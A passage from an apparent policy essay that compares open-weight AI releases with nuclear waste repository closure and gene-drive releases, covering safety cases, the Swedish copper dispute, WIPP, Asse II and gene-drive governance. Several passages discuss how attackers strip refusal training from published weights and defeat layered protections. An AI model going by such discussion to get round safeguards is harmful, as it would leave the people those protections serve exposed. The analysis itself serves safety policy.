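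| *MAIAM* | Its intended use and evidence of safety, for a regulator | Declarations and tests | Central; no public frontier weights |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Demonstrated safety against shared standards | An argument, with safety cases as a model | Central; restricted channels for risky models |

Only *Beyond the Binary* names safety cases as a model to follow, and it is a proposal without legal force. Among the rules in use, the European code comes closest to doing so. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for companies following the code, with a section on deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could put a full safety case there. For an open model, that section would need to explain why the risk stays acceptable after people modify the weights.

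The green zone comes close to requiring the same thing, because a developer must judge that the risk would remain acceptable after malicious modifications. But Concordia AI and Z.ai do not require a written argument that outsiders could challenge, or a statement in advance of what evidence would change the developer's mind. A developer could run every test in the framework, place its model in the green zone and publish the scores without explaining why it expects them to hold for copies it has not tested.

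## Safety cases for nuclear waste repositories after closure

Few of these rules require an AI developer to argue in writing that a system will stay safe after the developer has lost control of it. Engineers who bury nuclear waste have to make such an argument. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and no company or government can promise to guard it for that long. Several countries therefore plan to put it in a geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres underground, and seal the tunnels. In October 2026 Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a geological repository for spent fuel.

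### Passive safety

*Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2011), by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines disposal as placing waste somewhere with no intention of retrieving it, although retrieval may still be possible. Unlike stored waste, which is meant to be retrieved and always needs someone to look after it, a closed repository has no keeper. It relies on passive safety, which comes from the rock, the packaging and the solid form of the waste.

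Safety means something different for a closed repository than for a reactor, whose operators depend on cooling systems and operating limits. The IAEA's *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* evaluates a repository's overall safety on the assumption that such measures will not be effective.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, gives the fullest short account of the method in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013). The NEA accepts that future societies may monitor a closed site, but says the safety case must not depend on this because they may lose interest or the ability. The case also must not rely on archives, land registers or warning monuments to keep people out for more than a few centuries.

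### How engineers build the case

A post-closure safety case usually involves five pieces of work, which the engineers repeat as they learn more about the site:

1. They describe the barriers and what each has to do, such as keeping water away from the waste.
2. They list the features, events and processes that could affect the barriers, from fractures in the rock to corrosion and ice ages.
3. They combine these into scenarios, each a simplified account of how the repository might change.
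4. They calculate the radiation dose or risk to people in each scenario.
5. They collect evidence that does not depend on the calculation.

Scenarios should include failures as well as the expected course of events. In a 2005 study of a clay site, the French waste agency Andra first assumed that the repository worked as designed. It then assumed, in separate scenarios, that the seals failed, the waste containers failed early, and someone drilled into the site. In a last scenario, all the main safety functions failed to some extent. Andra could study the effects of failed seals without knowing how they would fail.

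Where a regulator sets a limit on risk, the calculation adds up the scenarios:

R = γ × (p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + …)

Here *p* is the chance that a scenario is causing exposure in a given year, *D* is the dose a person would receive that year, and *γ* converts dose into the chance of serious harm. Sweden's regulator uses 0.073 per sievert for *γ*. Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of causing a dose of 0.5 millisieverts (mSv), about a fifth of what an average person receives each year from natural sources. Its contribution is 0.073 × 0.01 × 0.0005, or about 4 in 10 million a year.

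NEA calls such doses indicators of how well the repository performs rather than forecasts, because nobody can know where people will live or what they will eat in 50,000 years. The ICRP, the international commission that recommends radiation limits, advises using very long-term doses to compare options, not to estimate harm to health.

Engineers can treat an uncertainty by showing that it makes no difference to safety, calculating its effect, or replacing it with a pessimistic assumption. They can also rule out an event as too unlikely, or agree with the regulator on a convention for handling it. Pessimistic assumptions are common, but the NEA warns that readers may take them as a sign of ignorance.

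Evidence from outside the models matters because the models cover periods too long for any experiment. Engineers point to natural analogues, which are old natural systems that resemble part of a repository, such as uranium deposits that have stayed in place for millions of years. Another line of evidence comes from the Gorleben salt dome in Germany, where the inner salt has had no contact with outside water for more than 200 million years. Analogues have a weakness, since geologists find the deposits that survived and not the ones that washed away. They show that long containment is possible, but not that a particular site will achieve it.

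### The Swedish and Finnish design

Sweden and Finland use the same basic design, developed by the Swedish waste company SKB. In the Finnish version, described in OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026), each canister has a cast-iron core to bear the load and a 5-centimetre copper shell to resist corrosion. Workers will lower the canisters to about 430 metres and surround them with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and closes the gap between canister and rock.

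The copper canister keeps water away from the fuel. The clay slows the water and dissolved chemicals that could attack the copper, and it would also slow any radioactive material that leaked from a canister. The bedrock keeps people away and keeps conditions around the clay stable. Jaakko Leino of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, told Mediafax (*O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume*, 2026) that safety does not depend on any single structure or material.

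Regulators set different limits for what may eventually get out.

| Authority | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP, as NEA summarises it | 0.3 mSv a year in the expected course of events; a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for less likely ones | Left to national regulators |
| United Kingdom's Health Protection Agency | A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Left to the safety case |
| Sweden | A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year | About 100,000 years at least, a million at most |
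| Finland | 0.1 mSv a year, then caps on the radioactivity released | The dose limit covers the first several thousand years |

The British figure comes from HPA's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes*. Sweden's limit is the strictest. Dividing its annual risk of one in a million by 0.073 per sievert gives a dose of about 0.014 mSv a year, roughly a twentieth of the ICRP's 0.3. After several thousand years, Finland limits the radioactive material leaving the rock instead of the dose to people. This is sensible because a cap on releases requires no assumptions about what future people will eat.

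### The dispute over copper

In 2011, SKB applied to build its repository at Forsmark. In its calculations, few if any of the copper canisters failed within a million years. This result depended on an argument from basic chemistry that the copper should corrode very slowly. Copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water, so once the oxygen left in the tunnels is gone, the main threat is sulphide in the groundwater, and little of that can get through the clay.

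Gunnar Hultquist and Peter Szakálos, corrosion researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, disputed the first step. They had measured hydrogen coming from copper in oxygen-free water, which they took as evidence that the water was corroding the metal. If they were right and the process continued, the shell might fail much sooner than SKB had calculated.

SKB responded by funding new experiments at Uppsala University, which did not reproduce the effect. It also calculated what would happen if the critics were right, and found that the clay would trap the hydrogen and slow the reaction so much that the canister would lose little copper. The calculation is more useful in a safety case because it holds whether or not the critics are right about the chemistry. The critics thought SKB had understated the problem and that laboratory tests with clean copper did not settle it.

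The government also wanted an opinion from outside the country, so it asked the NEA to organise an international review of SKB's safety case, which took about a year (Pescatore, 2014, *The International Peer Review under Aegis of the OECD/NEA*).

On 23 January 2018, two Swedish authorities gave the government opposite advice. The radiation safety regulator recommended approval. The Land and Environment Court, which had held weeks of hearings, recommended against approval unless SKB could show that the canister would be safe in the long term. It listed five uncertainties:

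- corrosion in water without oxygen;
- pitting by sulphide, including a "sauna effect" in which the canister's heat evaporates groundwater and leaves salt behind;
- cracking of the copper where sulphide attacks metal under stress;
- brittleness caused by hydrogen;
- the effect of radiation on the pitting, cracking and brittleness.

Safety engineers call such an item a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The regulator and the court disagreed mainly about what to do with defeaters that nobody had fully answered. The regulator thought the repository had enough overall margin to absorb them. The court thought the uncertainties were significant, that the regulator had not fully considered all of them, and that the applicant had to remove them. The court also wanted to know who would be responsible for the site after closure.

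SKB submitted more research on the copper in 2019, and the regulator again found it sufficient. The government approved the repository in January 2022, by which time Parliament had given the state final responsibility after closure. The court, bound by the government's decision, set the detailed conditions in 2024, and SKB broke ground in January 2025. The critics did not withdraw their objections, but a regulator had reviewed a written answer to each one, and a government that voters could remove had made the decision. No open-weight release so far has gone through a similar process.

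### Where Onkalo stands

Posiva, the company owned by Finland's nuclear utilities, began building its repository, Onkalo, before Sweden began building its own. It applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021. Yle's *Posiva ansöker om tillstånd att ta i bruk slutförvaringen av använt kärnbränsle* reported that researchers still disagreed at the time about how long the canisters would last, and that some thought the cast-iron core might crack.

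STUK was due to give its opinion by the end of 2023 but took until August 2026, partly because Posiva changed parts of the design during the review. *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, a STUK statement from December 2025, explains that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plan and still had to show how the new one would perform in the long term. Replacing one clay with another is a small change compared with fine-tuning a model, but STUK did not let Posiva rely on the earlier evidence for the new clay.

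HeadTopics' *Finlandia* (2026) reports that STUK has put more than 250 person-years into reviewing the project and has assessed safety over periods from 100,000 to a million years.

The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) sets out the terms. Posiva may bury fuel containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. It plans to place at most 60 canisters a year into the 2120s. It will then fill and close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the state.

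Posiva can't bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the plant, and the company has given no date for starting. Within ten years of the licence, Posiva must also submit a new periodic assessment and an updated argument for long-term safety. The safety case therefore stays open to correction for most of the century or so that burial will take.

### "Reasonable expectation" in New Mexico

The United States already buries long-lived waste from its weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which opened in 1999 in a salt bed about 650 metres down. The rules for WIPP define what counts as enough evidence more precisely than most rules do.

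The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the standard. It covers 10,000 years and requires a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet its limits. The EPA explains that proof over such a period is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". It then sets limits on the total release, *L*, that depend on how much waste the repository holds:

P(release > L) < 1/10

P(release > 10L) < 1/1,000

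For every million curies (a measure of radioactivity) of the long-lived elements that define this waste, *L* is 100 curies of plutonium over 10,000 years, or one part in 10,000. If several elements escape, their shares of the limit are added together.

The rule explicitly allows some chance of failure. A repository with an 8% chance of exceeding *L* would pass, provided that a release ten times as large was very unlikely. Setting limits at two points on the curve prevents an applicant from using a low average release to obscure a small chance of a disastrous one.

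The Department of Energy, which runs the site, tests compliance by drawing 300 sets of values for the uncertain quantities and simulating 10,000 possible futures with each. The EPA requires at least 95% statistical confidence that the average of the resulting curves meets the limits. Meeting this requirement shows that the department ran enough simulations, but doesn't show that the model is right. The "reasonable expectation" standard therefore allows uncertainty about the distant future but still requires the department to do its analysis carefully.

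Ten thousand years is partly a matter of policy. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so the share left at the end of the period is

0.5^(10,000/24,100) ≈ 75%

and it would take about 100,000 years to fall to 6%. In 2004 a federal court rejected a 10,000-year limit for another planned site, Yucca Mountain, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the EPA to look as far as the time of greatest risk. The EPA then extended that site's standard to a million years. A case can meet every limit within its chosen period and still stop before the worst of the danger.

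### Accidental intrusion

People are most likely to break into WIPP by drilling for oil or gas, because the site lies in a productive basin. The EPA lets the Department of Energy count on guards and fences for at most 100 years after closure. After that, the department must assume that people drill into the area at random, at the same rate as deep holes were drilled in the surrounding basin over the past century.

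In the original application of 1996, that gave 46.8 holes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The excavated area that holds most of the waste covers about 0.11 square kilometres, so the expected number of direct hits is

46.8 × 0.11 ≈ 5

If the hits are independent, the chance that drillers miss the waste for the whole period is e^−5, or less than 1%. The safety case therefore treats intrusion as near certain and estimates how much waste each hole would bring up. The department also asked the EPA to let it assume that markers and records would prevent nearly all drilling for several centuries, but the EPA refused.

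After years of heavy drilling in the region, the 2019 application assumed 99 holes per square kilometre, about twice the rate assumed 23 years earlier. The site's geology had not changed, but the assumption about human activity had, in a safety case that has to hold for 10,000 years. The EPA could take account of the new rate because it reviews the site every five years while it is operating, but nobody will be obliged to review it after closure.

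Some parts of the method are conventions. Under the rules, the department must assume that future drillers use today's equipment, since any other assumption would be guesswork. NEA supports conventions like this because no modelling or testing can show how people will behave in the far future. Other bodies avoid estimating the chance of intrusion. The Health Protection Agency recommends judging an accidental intrusion by the dose it would cause, since its likelihood is so uncertain. The IAEA suggests that designers need to do nothing more if people living around the site would receive less than 1 mSv a year after an intrusion. If the dose would be above 20 mSv a year, the IAEA suggests considering a different method of disposal.

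These rules all concern people who do not know what they are drilling into. Regulators generally leave out anyone who digs up the waste on purpose, reasoning that people who know about the danger and go ahead are responsible for the consequences, and that the present generation can't protect a future society from its own deliberate choices. This reasoning seems fair for a society that decides to recover its waste. It is less convincing for a small group that takes the waste to hurt others, but such a group would need mining equipment and a long time on a visible site.

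### Asse II

Water got into the Asse II nuclear waste repository in Lower Saxony within a few decades. Its operators began putting waste in the old salt mine in 1967, officially for research. HeadTopics' *Onkalo* reports that they left more than 125,000 drums there, mostly of low- and intermediate-level waste. They trusted the salt to keep water out and ignored experts who warned in 1979 that it could get in. In 1988, salt water was found flowing into the mine, but the public didn't learn of the problem until 2008.

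Salt is a good barrier when it is undisturbed. It creeps under pressure, so cracks and holes tend to close, and NEA cites a 90-year-old tunnel in a salt mine where researchers could observe this. At Asse, decades of mining had left large chambers, some near the edge of the salt. The surrounding rock pressed on the weakened structure, and cracks formed faster than the salt could close them. The general evidence about salt was sound, but it did not apply to a formation already hollowed out by mining.

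Tests of an AI model have the same weakness if they cover only the version its developer released.

Asse also lacked a proper post-closure safety case. The operators ran it under mining law, and the nuclear licensing process that would have required one did not apply until 2009. The federal government then took over, and in 2013 Parliament ordered the waste to be retrieved if that could be done safely. The plan was to begin in 2033, at a cost of billions of euros. The work will be slow and dangerous, but Germany can attempt it because the drums are all in one known place.

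### Closing in stages

Repository programmes put off the irreversible step for as long as they reasonably can. NEA describes a series of decisions on the site, construction, placing the first waste, partial backfilling and final closure, with a new or updated safety case for the major ones. At each decision the authorities can go ahead, ask for more work or step back, which can mean changing the design, choosing another site or removing waste already in the tunnels.

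French law goes further. An act of 2006 requires deep disposal to be reversible for at least 100 years. An act of 2016 defined reversibility as the ability of later generations to continue with the project or to reconsider earlier choices and change course. Only Parliament can authorise the final closure of Cigéo, the repository that Andra plans to build in clay in eastern France.

Until a repository is sealed, its tunnels need ventilation, pumps and guards, so the waste depends on the kind of human care that a repository is supposed to make unnecessary. A war or an economic collapse before then could leave the site half finished. This is why even programmes that value reversibility plan to give it up eventually.

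Operating a repository before closure also exposes mistakes that no post-closure model would show. In February 2014 a drum at WIPP burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface. The site stopped taking waste for almost three years while the operators cleaned it and changed the rules for packing drums. They could do this because they still had access to the tunnels and the records.

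### What carries over to open weights

Publishing a model's weights is like closing a repository, and a developer could adopt several of the rules that apply to closure.

| Rule for repositories | Equivalent for an open model |
|---|---|
| No credit for active control after a fixed date | No credit for filters, monitoring or account bans from the day of publication, and none for licence terms against anyone who would ignore them |
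| A stated period that the case covers | A number of years, with an attacker budget for the last year as well as the first |
| Scenarios in which barriers fail, singly and together | Tests with the refusals removed, missing knowledge put back and outside defences absent, and then all of these at once |
| An assumed rate of intrusion, taken from the record | An assumed number and strength of attackers, taken from what people did to earlier open models |
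| Closure in stages, with a fresh case for major decisions | A fresh case before vetted access, before hosting and before publication, with a result stated in advance that would stop the release |

The rule about active control excludes more of the existing arguments than any other rule. WIPP's safety case can count on guards for 100 years after closure, but an open model's developer should not count on any active control after the first download. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the closest equivalent to a passive barrier, because nobody has to maintain it. Refusal training also needs no maintenance, but it is a poor barrier because it can be removed so cheaply.

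Developers can also borrow repository engineers' practice of assuming that a barrier has failed without first explaining how. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss when it trained the model not to refuse before measuring what it could do. A developer who relies on DNA screening could do the same by asking how much harm would follow if an attacker found a supplier that did not screen. If that harm would be unacceptable, the safety case depends on a single barrier, and regulators would be unlikely to approve a repository that depended on only one.

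Staged release, as with GLM-5.3, is the closest existing practice in AI to the staged closure of a repository. Onkalo will operate for about a century before it closes, with its safety arguments updated along the way, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. A century would make no sense for software, but the length of a stage should depend on how long it takes to find serious mistakes, and two weeks seems very unlikely to be enough.

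The "reasonable expectation" standard could in principle apply to an open release too. A developer could state the highest probability it accepts for a given level of harm, as the EPA does with its two limits, and show its calculation. But the developer would have weaker evidence for its probabilities than WIPP's modellers, who can study a salt bed that has been stable for more than 200 million years. The record of what people do with highly capable open models covers a few years, and much of it is invisible to developers.

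### Where the comparison breaks down

Groundwater does not learn from failing to get through a repository's clay, and what happened at Asse does not help water get into Onkalo. People who attack a model do learn, and they share what works. Their ability to learn undermines the multi-barrier principle when it is applied to models, as well as the individual barriers. The NEA wants barriers that rely on different physical and chemical processes, so that one can make up for another's weakness. An attacker can look for a single method that defeats several of a model's protections, or defeat them one at a time.

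Radioactivity also decays, so a repository's barriers have to last for a very long but limited time. After roughly 100,000 years, spent fuel is about as hazardous as the uranium ore it came from. The IAEA says complete containment for all time is neither practicable nor necessary, because the hazard declines. Copies of a model do not decay, and they may become more useful to an attacker for a while as tools improve and computing gets cheaper.

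The most serious difference is deliberate attack. Repository engineers can reasonably leave it out of their calculations because accidents and natural processes are the main ways that waste could escape. For open weights, attack is the main threat, and a safety case that left it out would cover little more than careless use. Repository safety cases also assume that future drillers will use today's equipment, which is tolerable because nobody can predict future equipment any better. The same assumption fails for open weights because developers know that attackers' tools will improve within months.

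One deliberate threat to repositories that governments take seriously is that a state could recover plutonium from the spent fuel to make weapons. To guard against this, the IAEA supplements the copper, clay and rock barriers with separate requirements for nuclear security and for accounting for nuclear material, and its inspectors expect to keep monitoring a site after closure. Even a field that designs for safety without an operator therefore uses active oversight against people who mean harm, which is possible because the material stays where inspectors can find it.

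## Gene drives and other releases of living organisms

People have released living organisms on purpose for more than a century, mostly to control pests. Organisms move and reproduce, so people can rarely get them all back. In that respect, they resemble published weights more than buried spent fuel does, since the fuel stays where engineers put it. The hardest case for regulators is the gene drive, a genetic change that can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

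### How a gene drive spreads

An animal with one copy of a gene drive passes it to nearly all its offspring, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. Most current designs use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive sits on one of a pair of chromosomes and includes the genes for the cutting tool. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the tool cuts the matching place on the other chromosome, and the cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

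Let *P* be the share of cuts that the cell repairs this way. If mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, a drive with frequency *p* in one generation has this frequency in the next:

p′ = p + P × p × (1 − p)

Suppose someone adds mosquitoes with two copies of a drive to a wild population until they make up one in a thousand, and *P* is 0.9. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 0.1%. The drive would spread like this:

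| Generation | Frequency of the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 12 | 87% |
| 14 | Over 99% |

For a mosquito with a dozen generations a year, that takes a little over a year.

Real drives usually cost their carriers something. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to start spreading as

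f × (1 + P) > 1

where *f* is the carriers' fitness compared with wild animals. With an ordinary gene, *P* is zero, so the gene spreads only if it helps its carriers. The drives in published experiments typically had a *P* between 0.37 and 0.99. At 0.37, a drive can spread even if it makes its carriers a quarter less fit. Natural selection removes many laboratory modifications from the wild, but a developer cannot count on it to remove a drive.

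### The caged mosquitoes

Researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out two caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018, *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*). The drive targets a part of the *doublesex* gene that only females use. Males with the drive remain fertile, but females with two copies develop partly male features, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Males with one copy passed the drive to 95.9% of their offspring, and females with one copy to 99.4%.

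Each cage started with 300 wild females, 150 wild males and 150 males with one copy of the drive, which put the drive's frequency at 12.5%. In one cage, the drive reached every mosquito by the seventh generation, and the eighth produced no eggs. In the other, it stayed around 65 to 70% for several generations, and the population died out in the twelfth. Both results were within the range the researchers' simulations had predicted, but the populations died out four generations apart even though the cages started out identical.

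Females with one copy of the drive had only about half the normal number of larvae, although Kyrou and colleagues describe them as "fully fertile" in their discussion. Even with this reduction, the drive's frequency should grow by roughly 45% a generation while it is rare, averaged over the two sexes.

Drives usually fail because of resistance. If a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, it can leave a small mutation that stops the tool from cutting there again. In mosquitoes, resistance to an earlier drive aimed at a different gene appeared as early as the second generation, and the drive stopped spreading. Kyrou and colleagues chose *doublesex* because a mutation there will probably break the gene. They found several mutations at the target site, and none appeared to leave a working gene. They also checked DNA from 765 wild mosquitoes and found one natural variant at the site,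 which the tool could still cut in a laboratory test.

They nevertheless declined to call the drive resistance-proof, and their caution was justified. Each of their samples contained at least 359 mosquitoes, or 718 copies of the gene. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a working resistant mutation that occurs once in a million copies, but a wild population of tens of millions would contain dozens of copies of it. Sixty failed attacks on a language model could likewise miss a rare attack that would succeed among the many more attempts made after release.

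Later experiments came closer to field conditions. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* describes tests in large indoor cages, where mosquitoes of mixed ages could feed and mate more naturally. The drive suppressed the population completely within a year, and no resistance emerged. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* (2026) reports that the same research programme published results in December 2025 for a second drive, which makes most offspring male and also eliminated caged populations.

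Even a large cage has no predators, weather or neighbouring populations, so researchers have to use models to study their effects. North, Burt and Godfray (2020), in *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive*, simulated the spread of a *doublesex* drive over a million square kilometres of West Africa. Researchers can fully check such a prediction only by releasing the drive.

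### How few animals it takes

Resistance may not stop an escaped drive, although many people had hoped it would. Noble and colleagues simulated a population of 500 animals in which the drive made carriers 10% less fit and mutations that blocked it did not reduce fitness. They assumed a *P* of 0.5, which is low compared with most published drives. Releasing ten animals with the drive nearly guaranteed that it would take hold.

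In a simulation of five populations of 100 animals with occasional migration between them, 15 animals carrying the drive were released into one population. If one animal moved between populations every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to reach at least one other population.

More than half the population would have to be resistant before the release to keep the drive's average peak below 10%. Large broods help contain the drive a little, because chance matters more when a few parents produce most of the next generation. For mosquitoes, the equivalent of releasing ten animals is releasing about 70, which is still very few.

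Noble and colleagues modelled only drives that alter a population without shrinking it. A drive like Kyrou's could kill off a local population before any carrier leaves, but Noble and colleagues warn against assuming this until someone has modelled it. They also think most laboratory drives would do little ecological damage if they escaped, and worry more that a public backlash could delay work on malaria.

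In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) conclude that self-spreading gene drives are best suited to problems like malaria, where the aim is to affect the whole species. Conservation is harder because a pest in one country can be native to another. New Zealand, for example, aims to eradicate its possums by 2050, but the same species belongs in Australia. They therefore call for open international discussion before anyone uses a self-spreading drive for conservation.

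### Testing when the trial may be the release

In most fields, a small trial limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it might not for a self-spreading gene drive, so the order of the tests matters a great deal. Developers of gene-drive mosquitoes generally plan to follow steps like these.

| Step | What it can show | Whether researchers can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory colony | Inheritance, fertility, resistance | Yes, by killing the colony |
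| Small cages, then large indoor ones | Whether the drive spreads and reduces the population | Yes, if none escape |
| Field release of a related strain without a drive | Survival, mating, how far the insects fly, whether local teams can run a release | Largely, since the change should fade |
| Drive release at an isolated site | How the drive behaves in the wild | Doubtful, since a few migrants could spread it |
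| Wider releases | Effects on disease and on other species | No |

*Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, set out a phased pathway for gene drive organisms, from preparation and laboratory work through field research and staged release to monitoring afterwards. The committee found too little evidence to support releasing the organisms but enough promise to justify laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. Noble and colleagues objected to the support for field trials because a "contained" trial could itself start an uncontrolled spread.

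The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on modified mosquitoes also describes testing that moves from the laboratory to confined trials and then to staged open releases, with criteria for continuing or stopping along the way. In 2020, European Food Safety Authority experts assessed whether the authority's existing guidelines for modified insects would work for gene drives. They found the general approach adequate but the guidance insufficient in some areas.

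Assessors cannot observe a full release in advance, so they rely heavily on pathways-to-harm analysis. They begin with something worth protecting, such as human health or a native species, and write out every step by which the release could damage it. For example, a drive might increase disease if all of the following happened:

1. The drive greatly reduces the target mosquito.
2. Another mosquito species moves into the space it leaves.
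3. That species spreads some disease more effectively than the first one did.
4. Existing control measures fail to hold it back.

The researchers then look for the step that is easiest to test. Harm by this route requires all four steps, so strong evidence against any one of them rules out the route. In 2021, Connolly and colleagues applied this method to simulated releases of the *doublesex* drive in West Africa. They identified eight kinds of harm and 46 plausible pathways to them, with a plan for testing each.

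Writing the steps down also lets outsiders identify which one they dispute, which they cannot do when a developer gives only an overall judgment about a model. But the method covers only the pathways someone has thought of.

### Drives that fade, and drives that overwrite

Biologists have designed several kinds of genetic modification to die out on their own. The simplest kind does not use a gene drive. Oxitec, a British biotechnology company, released modified male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes in the Florida Keys whose female offspring die young. Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended* reports that Oxitec collected more than 22,000 eggs, that only males hatched from them, and that the gene lasted about three generations. The trial is one of the few outdoor tests of self-limitation, but these figures are the company's own, and the trial was not designed to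 measure any effect on disease.

Other designs use a drive but restrict it:

- In a **split drive**, the gene for the cutting tool sits elsewhere in the genome and does not copy itself, so it becomes rarer with each generation and the drive runs down.
- A **daisy-chain drive** extends the same idea. One element drives a second, which drives a third, but nothing drives the first. As each element in the chain disappears, the next one loses its advantage.
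- A **threshold drive** spreads only when it is already common. If the threshold is 30%, then 100 carriers arriving in a neighbouring population of 10,000 make up about 1%, and the drive should die out there.

Champer, Kim and colleagues modelled several designs with thresholds in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (2020). Smidler, Pai and colleagues built a two-part system that disrupts a gene females need, described in *A confinable female-lethal population suppression system in the malaria vector, Anopheles gambiae* (2023). These results come from simulations and laboratory insects, and nobody has yet shown in the wild that a restricted drive stays where its designers want it. A drive that fades also has to be released repeatedly and in far greater numbers, which is a serious drawback for a programme covering much of a continent.

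A reversal drive is meant to undo an earlier release by targeting the first drive's sequence and replacing it as the new drive spreads. DiCarlo and colleagues showed in 2015 that one drive could overwrite another in yeast. Taxiarchi and colleagues reported in 2021 that mosquitoes carrying a protein that blocks CRISPR stopped a suppression drive from eliminating caged populations. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish whether either method would work in a wild population spread over several countries.

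Overwriting a drive also wouldn't restore the original population. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* objects that the CRISPR system would remain in the gene pool, so the remedy would add more synthetic material to the wild. If officials noticed a fault in the tenth generation of the example above, the drive would already make up 45% of gene copies, and the reversal drive would need more generations to spread. Any ecological damage in the meantime would remain, and if a species had died out, there would be no population left to correct.

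A reversal drive is best treated as an emergency measure with an unknown chance of working, so it is a poor reason to approve a release that would otherwise be rejected.

### What governments and conservationists decided

The main international text is a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* decision calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider introducing gene-drive organisms only when three conditions hold:

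- Scientists have assessed the risks of that particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, the project has sought or obtained the consent, or the approval and involvement, of indigenous peoples and local communities whom it might affect.

The conditions explicitly cover experimental releases, so calling a release a trial does not exempt it. But the decision "calls upon" governments instead of binding them, and repeats "where appropriate" without defining the term. Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted, but Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reports that they still hailed the result as a landmark. The treaty's members later welcomed guidance on assessing drive organisms, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), and that guidance is also voluntary.

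The staged approach had a practical test in Burkina Faso in 2025. Target Malaria, a research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, had worked there since 2012. Its next step was to release mosquitoes in the field that produced mostly male offspring but had no gene drive. Target Malaria (2025) reports that it had approval from the national biosafety and environmental agencies, an ethics committee and the communities at its field sites. On 11 August it released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

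A week later, police sealed the project's laboratories. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that researchers killed the mosquitoes in their insectary and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) quotes a local coalition that had opposed the release partly because the effects of future gene-drive mosquitoes might be irreversible.

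*Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the decision set Target Malaria back by years and disrupted plans in Uganda. The decision also shows why the order of the steps matters. The government changed its mind eleven days after the release, when spraying one village was still a plausible response and any surviving mosquitoes carried a modification that should fade. If the mosquitoes had carried a working drive, the reversal might have come too late.

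Regulators and villagers gave their approval, but it remained unsettled who had the final say. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that African countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also raised the issues of liability for harm and how anyone would stop a release, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026).

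At the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) that October, Motion 133 proposed a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The motion failed by one vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* and a campaign group that supported it, in GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). IUCN's members include governments and conservation groups, and its votes have no legal force. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) shows that the drafters had also considered the milder phrase "precautionary deferment".

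Members also adopted a policy of judging each case separately, with 88% in favour. IUCN (2025) describes the policy as neither supporting nor opposing the technology. It calls for criteria for deciding whether to proceed at each stage, enforceable conditions on containment and monitoring, and rules on liability. Assessors should consider whether anyone could remedy a bad outcome, and what would happen if nobody acted. They should also assess risks and benefits separately, so that an attractive benefit doesn't bias the estimate of the risk.

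Delegates debated synthetic biology intensely at the biodiversity convention's scientific meeting in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). In October, the convention's members met in Yerevan and adopted decisions on subjects including synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. As of November, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030, and scientists in Uganda are studying a contained male-biased strain that has no gene drive.

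### Releases with a track record

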